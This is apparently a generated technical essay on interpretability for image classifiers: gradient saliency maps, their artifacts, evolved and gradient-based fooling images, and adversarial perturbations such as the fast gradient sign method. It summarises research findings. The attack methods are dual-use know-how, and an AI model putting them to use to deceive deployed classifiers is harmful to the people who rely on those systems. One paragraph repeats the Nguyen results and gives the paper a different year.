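# Artifacts in gradient-based saliency maps and images that fool convolutional networks

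## What a gradient saliency map measures

A saliency map is an image-sized map that gives each pixel a value for its supposed importance to an image classifier's output. Researchers use these maps to check what evidence a classification is based on, such as whether a network that labels a photograph "boat" responds to the boat or to the water around it. The simplest kind, the gradient saliency map, marks the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. Changing an image step by step along the same gradient can also produce fooling images, which mean nothing to a person but which the network classifies with near certainty. These images are one reason to question how closely a network's sensitivities relate to the way it classifies ordinary photographs. Another reason is that both saliency maps and generated images can contain artifacts, patterns that come from the computation itself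 or from the network's response to unnatural inputs and that can be hard to distinguish from evidence.

### From pixels to scores and back

A colour photograph reaches a classifier as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for pictures from the ImageNet collection, that makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network sends them through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights slide across the array and produce a weighted sum at each position; one grid may respond to vertical edges, another to patches of green. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative result with zero. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the array. The last layers weigh everything that remains and produce one number per class, the class score or logit, $S_c$. The softmax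 function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. This is one reason to take the gradient of the class's score instead of its probability.

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the network's error depends on each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output towards the input. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation starts from a single class score $S_c$ and continues to the pixels. A convolution passes derivatives back through a flipped copy of its weights. A ReLU passes a derivative back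 where its own input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, and max-pooling sends the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value. The result is the input gradient, which consists of 150,528 derivatives, one for each input value. Each derivative is the rate at which $S_c$ would change if that value changed and all the others stayed fixed.

### The map of 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a picture. They began with a classifier simple enough to read directly, a linear one:

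$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as one long column of numbers, $w_c$ holds a weight for each of them and $b_c$ is a constant. In such a model, they argued, the size of a weight gives the importance of the pixel it multiplies. A deep network is far from linear over pixel space as a whole, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

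$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights of this approximation are the input gradient at $I_0$, so the reading of weights as importance seemed to carry over. To get one value per pixel, they took the absolute value of each derivative and then the largest of the three colour channels $k$ at row $i$, column $j$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

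A pixel whose three derivatives are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7, the largest absolute value. This discards the sign, so a bright spot in the map may be a place where more light would either raise or lower the score. Computing a map takes a single backward pass, although each published map is the average of ten, computed from cropped and mirrored versions of the picture.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted large values in the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, so they used the map for the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet competition, which required a box around the object. Their network had trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes. For each test image, they took the top 5% of pixels by saliency as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples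 of the background's. A segmentation algorithm called GraphCut used these samples to divide the whole image into foreground and background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for the five highest-scoring classes. On 46.4% of the test images, none of the five answers was right (the top-5 error). The challenge winner, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The Simonyan group's entry from the year before, also trained with boxes and on the same data, had an error of 50.0%.

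A localization error of 46.4% is a good result for a by-product of a classifier, and it was the early case for the method. Part of that error did not come from the map. The network left the correct class out of its top five on 17.7% of the validation images, and a wrong class counts as a miss wherever the box falls. But the result also depended partly on GraphCut, which Simonyan and colleagues added because the map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

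A box drawn by a person records where the object is, which may not be what the network used. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. A map is plausible if it agrees with human boxes, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the network uses. A map can cover the box perfectly while the network relies on something outside it.

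### Sensitivity and importance

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a car detector. A sensitivity map shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but most people who look at the map want to know what makes the image a car.

For an image of two pixels with brightnesses $a$ and $b$, the classifier $f = 3a - 0.5b$ has derivatives 3 and −0.5, so its saliency map is (3, 0.5) for every image. When $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, the score of −2 comes entirely from $b$, yet the map ranks $a$ six times as high. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raised this objection to the 2013 reading: a linear classifier's gradient does not depend on the image, so it can hardly show what matters in a particular one. (Vedaldi also co-authored the 2013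 paper, which used the linear model as its motivating example.) They argued that the problem is smaller in a deep network but remains, and that it may explain why gradient maps look diffuse, with strong responses where the picture holds no obvious information. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As Sarpong and Commey note, its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, so the two-pixel objection applies in full within any one piece.

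An obvious fix is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. For the image above that gives (0, −2), which credits each pixel with its actual contribution and adds up to the score. Fong and Vedaldi derive this product from how the output responds when one starts to delete pixels, and Montavon and colleagues show that the products add up exactly to the output in ReLU networks without constant terms. However, a black pixel has the value zero, so it can never receive any credit, even in a picture of a black cat. The unmultiplied map still correctly measures how the score responds to changes in the pixels. Brightening $a$ by one unit raises the score by 3, whether or not $a$ was dark to begin with.

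Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, found a different problem with linear models. In their example, the first pixel holds a quantity $y$ that the model must recover plus a disturbance $\epsilon$, and the second pixel holds $\epsilon$ alone. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second pixel from the first leaves $y$. The saliency map takes the absolute values of these weights, so it is (1, 1), although the second pixel contains no information about $y$. Multiplying by the input does not help here. With $y = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the products are 2.5 and −2, and both include the disturbance.

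The gradient map correctly shows that the model uses the second pixel to cancel the disturbance, but it misleads a viewer who assumes that bright pixels mark where the evidence about the object is. Kindermans and colleagues also checked the neurons of VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, and found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did. They take this as a sign that deep networks, too, use much of their weights to cancel disturbances.

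A gradient can also vanish at the very input that did all the work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

If a function's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1, its derivative at $x = 2$ is zero. The saliency map is therefore blank, even though $x$ produced the whole output, and multiplying the derivative by the input still gives zero. This problem, called gradient saturation, affects smooth functions nearly as badly. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ has an output of about 0.993 at $x = 1$ but a derivative of about 0.034. Sundararajan and colleagues treat saturation as a violation of a minimal requirement that if an input differs from a reference input in a single feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must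 get some of the credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In the ReLU example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full output of 1. The method requires choosing a reference, and the path from a black image passes through dimmed copies of the photograph that may not have appeared in the network's training data.

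There is still disagreement about flat regions, where the gradient is zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of a ReLU whose input is −2. Its output and gradient are both zero, although a moderate increase in the input would activate it. The paper treats this as a flaw in both plain and integrated gradients. That seems slightly unfair to integrated gradients, which only divide up the difference in output between the input and the reference, and so have nothing to divide when the two outputs are equal. In Sarpong and Commey's survey, the plain gradient map is no longer among the established methods for convolutional networks, but several of the methods that are, including integrated gradients, compute the same derivatives.

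### Directions that lead away from natural images

A user who wants only sensitivities still needs to know which changes the network is sensitive to. Fong and Vedaldi point out that the Taylor expansion behind the map covers arbitrary displacements from the image. In their view, the meaning of an explanation depends largely on which changes to the input it considers.

Most changes to a photograph do not produce another photograph. Choosing all 150,528 pixel values at random produces coloured static, and changing a single pixel produces a speck. Researchers therefore picture natural images as lying on or near an image manifold, a small, roughly surface-like part of pixel space. From any photograph, a few directions run along the manifold, such as a shift in the light or a dog turning its head, and many more lead off it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021)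 gives an estimate of between 26 and 43 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet pictures, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Using the higher figure, a random direction has on average 43/150,528 of its squared length along the manifold, or about 0.03%. The manifold is an idealisation and its dimension an estimate, but even if the true dimension were ten times higher, the share would be only about 0.3%.

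This does not mean that 99.97% of a saliency map concerns unnatural images. Training shapes the gradient, so it is not a random direction, and how much of it lies along the manifold is an empirical matter. What one can do is split it, as *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) does, into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it:

$$w = w_{\parallel} + w_{\perp}$$

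For a small step $v$ along the manifold, $w^{\top} v = w_{\parallel}^{\top} v$. To first order, $w_{\perp}$ therefore does not affect how the score differs between nearby natural images, but the saliency map still includes all of it.

Suppose that, in the two-pixel classifier, neighbouring pixels are equally bright in all natural images, so $a = b$. The gradient (3, −0.5) then splits into (1.25, 1.25) along the manifold and (1.75, −1.75) off it. On natural images the score is 2.5 times the common brightness, so the two pixels' contributions can't be told apart. The map's six-to-one ratio between the pixels comes entirely from the off-manifold component, which doesn't affect the score of any natural image.

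Fong and Vedaldi wanted explanations of a network "under normal operating conditions". A network's normal operating behaviour is its response to images of the kind it was trained on and receives in use. In their account, artifacts belong to a set of images that a network is very unlikely to receive in normal operation. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's output, and they measure its faithfulness by its expected prediction error, which depends on a probability distribution over images. The rule behind a gradient map is the Taylor formula. It predicts well, almost by construction, over minute random changes to the pixels, but it may still predict badly over the other photographs that the network will receive.

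The off-manifold part of a gradient is a real property of the network, and Fong and Vedaldi grant that artifacts explain part of a network's behaviour. It matters to anyone who studies adversarial examples, which are natural images with a slight, often imperceptible change that makes the network misclassify them. But someone who uses a saliency map to find out why a network classified a photograph as a boat is asking about its normal operating behaviour. A gradient covers every direction in pixel space, and most of those directions lead away from natural images. Only experiments can show whether a given map, or an image generated from the same gradient, still describes how the network treats the images it processes in use.

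## Generated images that networks classify with near certainty

The input gradient also shows how to change an image to raise its score for a class, by increasing the pixel values with positive derivatives and decreasing those with negative ones. Gradient ascent repeats this step many times, recomputing the gradient after each one. Even starting from a blank image, it can produce an image with a very high score for a chosen class. Whether that image resembles the class is a rough test of what the score responds to.

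### Climbing the gradient of a class score

Simonyan and colleagues generated such class images in the same 2013 paper that introduced the saliency map. For each class $c$ they looked for the image

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term, an L2 penalty, adds up the squares of all pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The values are measured from the average training image, so a value of zero means an average colour. Without the penalty, the search could keep raising the score by making the colours ever more extreme. Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image, left the network's weights fixed and climbed to a local maximum, then added the average image back. Each step follows

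$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I$$

The first part is the same derivative used for the saliency map. Computing the map requires evaluating it once, at a photograph, while searching for a class image requires evaluating it at each successive generated image.

The search ends where the gradients of the class score and the penalty cancel, so $\partial S_c / \partial I = 2\lambda I^*$ at the finished class image. A saliency map drawn there would be a copy of the class image without its signs and colours. For the two-pixel classifier $f = 3a - 0.5b$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the class image is (3, −0.5) and the saliency map is (3, 0.5). In a linear model the two are practically the same picture, but a deep network's gradient varies with the input image, so a class image reflects the network's sensitivities at a point that may be far from any photograph.

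The pictures contained recognisable fragments such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, with several aspects of a class in one image. Simonyan and colleagues thought they illustrated how the network represented each class. When they maximised the softmax probability instead of the class score, the images were less clear. They did not report how confidently the network classified the finished images.

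### Evolved images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images to maximize the confidence of two trained networks. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, had a top-1 error of 42.6%, meaning that its highest-scoring class was wrong that often. LeNet, a smaller network for classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, had an error of 0.94%.

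Most of the images came from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that needs no gradient. It stores the best image found so far for every class. In each round it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and passes it through the network. If the network gives the mutated image a higher confidence for any class than that class's stored image, the mutated image replaces it. An image stored for one class can therefore be the ancestor of an image stored for another.

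Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that starts out random and mutates independently, so the pictures look like television static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution changes this network, and a single mutation can alter the whole picture. A sine function in the network makes a pattern repeat, and a Gaussian function makes it symmetrical. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped for recognisable images, and there was reason to expect them from CPPNs. On the website Picbreeder, people had bred CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top classification often matched the name a picture's breeder had given it.

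"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (Nguyen et al., 2015) used evolutionary algorithms to generate images that LeNet, trained on MNIST, would classify as digits with high confidence. The paper evolved images in two ways, either pixel by pixel or with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which generate regular patterns. With the pixel method, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both methods. The CPPN images had more structure, such as vertical bars for the digit 1, but people would not have recognized them as digits.

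ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on the validation photographs it classified correctly. AlexNet's median on all validation photographs was 60.3%.

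The search had the most trouble producing high-confidence images for the dog and cat classes. ImageNet has many such classes, so the network may have learned them from more data and overfitted less. The search may also have struggled to find an image that scores high for one breed and low for similar breeds, which a high softmax probability requires. Nguyen and colleagues leave both explanations open.

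Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image. The search started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable. Adding an L2 penalty made them easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%. Stronger blurring after each step made some images clearer still, but many classes never reached 99%. So a generated image looks like a dog partly because of the constraints that researchers put on the search. Simonyan and colleagues' class images were also made with such a constraint.

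### Other networks and retrained networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images fool a network only because of quirks in its particular weights. They evolved CPPN images on one network and showed them to another with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident for 27.3%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet.

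These images therefore contain patterns that separately trained networks associate with the same class, along with details tuned to one network. Averaging several networks gave limited protection, since an evolutionary search against three architectures at once still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Training LeNet to recognize fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class of 6,000 fooling images, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. They added those images to the class and repeated the cycle until they had fifteen networks. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the fifteenth network still classified newly evolved images with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had fallen to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh,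 but it rose again each time.

The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. A new AlexNet, trained with 9,000 fooling images as class 1,001 (about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has), classified newly evolved images with a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. However, the network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the fooling class, although people could recognise those pictures. It had learned to detect the look of CPPN images, which are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The drop to 11.7% therefore shows resistance to one style of image but is weak evidence of resistance to images from other sources.

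### Class regions without data

Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images to how classifiers are trained. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of each label $y$ given an image $X$. It is trained to separate photographs of different classes, which hardly constrains the class boundaries where there are no photographs. Every possible image still falls into some class region, and most of a region may contain no training data.

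Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of fruit by the share of orange in the picture. The training pictures lie at 0.2 and 0.4, so the boundary is at 0.3. A plain orange rectangle, at 1.0, is seven times as far from the boundary as any training picture. If confidence grows with this distance, the classifier assigns higher confidence to the rectangle than to any of the fruit pictures.

A generative model learns the joint probability $p(y, X)$, from which it can compute $p(X)$, the probability of the image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a model's label could be treated as unreliable when $p(X)$ is low, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. This remedy looked less promising after later work found that some generative models give high probability to images from outside their training distribution. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away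 from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reviews that work.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a more specific account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The paper is mainly about adversarial examples, slightly altered photographs that a network misclassifies. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these errors occur because deep networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

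Adding a change $\eta$ to the input of a linear model changes its score by $w^{\top}\eta$. If no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. All the contributions then have the same sign:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^{\top}\eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

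Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute weight. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 in each value, the score moves by

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. But if a rival class's score stays the same, a gain of 5.9 in a class's score multiplies its odds by about 365, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 79%.

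Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015, almost 400 times less than if every change pushed it in the same direction. A classifier can therefore be steady under camera noise and still be very sensitive to one particular pattern of equally faint changes.

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the weights with a gradient. Their fast gradient sign method uses

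$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right)$$

where $J$ is the training error for the correct label. This gradient is a weighted combination of the class scores' input gradients, so it comes from the same backward pass as a saliency map. The map keeps the sizes of the derivatives and drops their signs, whereas the attack keeps the signs and drops the sizes. A pixel that looks dark in the map can thus contribute as much to the change in the image as a bright one.

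On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a maxout network (each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. People could still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, $\epsilon = 0.1$ produced an error rate of 87.15%. On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 altered GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

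The linear account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all learn something close to the same linear classifier, they will be sensitive to input changes in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for a maxout network on a softmax regression model, which is linear up to the softmax. When both models misclassified an example, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

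An appendix to "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" applies the paper's linearity argument to fooling images, in reply to Nguyen and colleagues. A linear model's predictions become more extreme with distance from the data, so finding a confident mistake should take hardly any search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to their maxout network for MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression erred on 59.8% of the samples, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only near stored reference points, made no such errors.

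Two problems somewhat weaken the noise results. About two-thirds of the values in such a Gaussian sample lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so no camera or scanner could produce these images. The labels were also very uneven, and on CIFAR-10 the network classified 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes. To obtain a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step to the noise, which worked 75.3% of the time on average and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. They concluded that long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the elaborate patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' images came from the search method.

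Other researchers have disputed that linearity explains adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the linear pieces that a ReLU network passes through along a line in pixel space. Under the linear account, a photograph and its adversarial version should lie in the same piece. They lay in different ones, and the adversarial direction crossed more borders between pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The result does rule out strict linearity, but a function can still rise fairly steadily across many borders if its slope changes little at each one. A steady rise is enough for small pixel changes to add up to a large effect.

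Another explanation does not depend on linearity. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a simple artificial dataset in many dimensions. They proved that, for any model of this dataset, the error rate limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Even a small number of ordinary test errors therefore means that most inputs in the dataset are close to an error. They present this as a hypothesis for natural images, whose geometry is far less well understood.

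### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a version of the claim about distance for ReLU networks. The linear pieces of such a network are convex, and there are finitely many of them. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The path moves outward in a straight line, and since the pieces are convex, it can't return to one that it has left. It must therefore end up in a piece that it never leaves. From there on, the differences between the class scores change linearly with $\alpha$, and unless two classes have identical weights in that piece, one class pulls ahead of all the others for almost every starting point. The softmax then brings its probability as close to one as desired:

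$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k P_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

Two classes with scores of $2t$ and $t$ show how quickly this happens. The first class has the probability

$$\frac{e^{2t}}{e^{2t} + e^{t}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

which is 0.73 at $t = 1$ and 0.99995 at $t = 10$. The ratio between the scores is two to one throughout, but the softmax depends on their difference, and that has grown from 1 to 10. No new evidence for the class has appeared along the way.

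Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, so $\alpha$ cannot grow without limit. They therefore multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values to the permitted range to produce valid images. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After clipping, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with coloured specks.

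Training can reduce the problem within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch and penalised confident predictions on them. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the confidence of a uniform guess among ten classes. However, a gradient search close to the noise images still found inputs with an average confidence of 98.5%, much as evolution had found new images against each retrained LeNet. The figure dropped to 11.2% only when they also ran this search during training and penalised the most confident input it found. The error on ordinary test photographs did not increase. Average confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects, taken from the classes of the related collection CIFAR-100, was 76.4% both before and after.

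### Stitching, keyboards and static

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their CPPN fooling images contain features of the class the network assigns them. The baseball image has red stitching on a white background, the starfish image combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. Evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart from the others, not the whole object. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. They took this as a sign that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure.

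On this reading, the images reveal something about how the network classifies photographs. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can see the features too. They showed 200 people 48 CPPN images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked which one the network had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Agreement was above chance even for eight images of static.

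Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on only two images counted as above chance. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. A few images accounted for much of the effect, including one labelled as a chain-link fence that does resemble a chain-link fence.

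Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments with ten of the images. For one, a glowing orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano, they offered participants the labels volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, which fitted the curve about equally well. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similarly plausible and 49.8% of the time when they were random, against 25% by chance. People had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, while the network assigned more than 99% confidence to one of 1,000 labels. For newly generated static that fooled AlexNet and ResNet-18, a more recent convolutional network, participants agreed with the networks at chance level overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any individual image.

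*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that slight adversarial changes to photographs also influence people's judgements. Static that means nothing to people could still contain patterns that predict a class in real photographs. But the objection that fooling images contain real class features holds for only some of them. Even for the baseball, the generated image shows that stitching is enough to produce a high score, not that the network depends on stitching when it classifies a real baseball. Erasing the stitching from photographs could test that.

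### Fooling newer classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another without a stack of convolutions. They also tried a much simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and the number of images each search could test per class.

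| Classifier | CPPN evolution (2,000) | Direct evolution (8,000) | Direct evolution (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures in the first two columns are close to the 2014 figures of 88.11% and 21.59%. The third column shows that static failed on most ImageNet classes in 2014 because the search was too short. Goodfellow and colleagues were right to suspect that ImageNet might need more optimisation, but patterns from a CPPN were not necessary. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was the easiest to fool with static. SPOOF images are almost entirely black because the search changed only 1.25% to 3.62% of the pixels, depending on the network. Features such as a baseball's stitching or a grid of buttons are therefore unlikely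 to explain the networks' confidence in these images.

Retraining helped less than it had on ImageNet in 2014. Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class with 10,000 training images but retrained only the network's last layer. SPOOF still reached a median of at least 97% on all three classifiers, with a limit of 150,000 tests per class instead of 50,000. The only large drop, from 79.5% to 2.6%, was for direct evolution on ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues had trained all of their second AlexNet, which may account for much of the difference. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer has to separate fooling images from photographs using features that the search already exploits.

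In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed a correctly classified photograph as much as possible while using a gradient search to keep the network's label the same. On CIFAR-10, the images became coloured noise, but the network still gave them their original labels with nearly 100% confidence. Detectors that look for low confidence caught none of these images. A detector that compares the network's internal features with those of its training images caught all of them until Borji included it in the search.

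Some of the original object survived in the noise. A second, separately trained network still recognised 48.5% of the most heavily changed CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 15% when Borji added random noise of equal strength instead. On ImageNet photographs, where he used the convolutional networks ResNet-152 and VGG-16, the second network kept the label for about 10% of the moderately changed images and none of the most heavily changed ones. At the highest level of change, the pattern that preserved the label was therefore specific to one network. The only direct evidence on people comes from a pilot with five participants.

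None of these experiments covers the large models trained on images from across the web, and there is evidence that such models handle strange pictures well. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, reports that the best of them match or slightly surpass people overall, although people still did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion, vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. But the benchmark applies the same distortions for every model, to pictures that have a correct answer, whereas a fooling image has no correct answer and has been tuned by a search to one network's responses. A model could therefore do well on distorted photographs and still be confidently wrong in large regions of pixel space.

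## Deletion masks that exploit artifacts instead of removing the object

The searches that produce fooling images can change every pixel freely. Fong and Vedaldi used a much more constrained search and still got artifacts. They wanted to find the part of a photograph that a classifier relies on, which should be the smallest region whose deletion makes the class score collapse. They had an algorithm delete regions and measured how far the score fell. In some photographs, the algorithm left the object in place and added a small pattern that stopped the network from recognising it.

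### The deletion objective

The method produces a perturbation mask $m$, which gives every pixel $u$ a value between 1 (untouched) and 0 (fully deleted). If $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the photograph $x_0$ after the deletion and $f_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, the search looks for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term adds up how much the mask deletes and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. The second is the class probability that remains after the deletion. A good mask is therefore small and makes the class probability low. Fong and Vedaldi also describe searching for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score.

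They tried three kinds of deletion. Two of them blend each pixel with a substitute:

$$m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,s(u)$$

Here $s(u)$ is either a constant average colour or random noise drawn separately for each pixel. The third kind of deletion blurs the photograph, more strongly where the mask value is lower. A person could remove a cup from a picture by taking the cup off the table and photographing the table. Fong and Vedaldi wanted plausible changes like this, but they had no access to the process that generates photographs, so they used the three deletions as approximations.

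The search runs by gradient descent, usually for 300 steps. For a constant colour $\mu$, the chain rule gives the effect of each mask value on the score as

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m(u)} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_k(u)} \left(x_{0,k}(u) - \mu_k\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. The first factor is a derivative with respect to a pixel value, as in a saliency map, but the search evaluates it at the partly deleted image and then moves on. Over 300 steps it can follow these derivatives well away from anything that looks like a photograph.

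### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two failures, both on photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. For a picture of a cup, they combined all three deletions and minimised the probabilities of the five highest-scoring classes. The resulting mask added highly structured swirls along the rim instead of covering the cup. For a picture of a pole against the sky, they used only the constant colour. The mask left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. GoogLeNet no longer classified either altered picture correctly. The second mask, if read as a saliency map, would suggest that the network recognises the pole by patches of empty sky.

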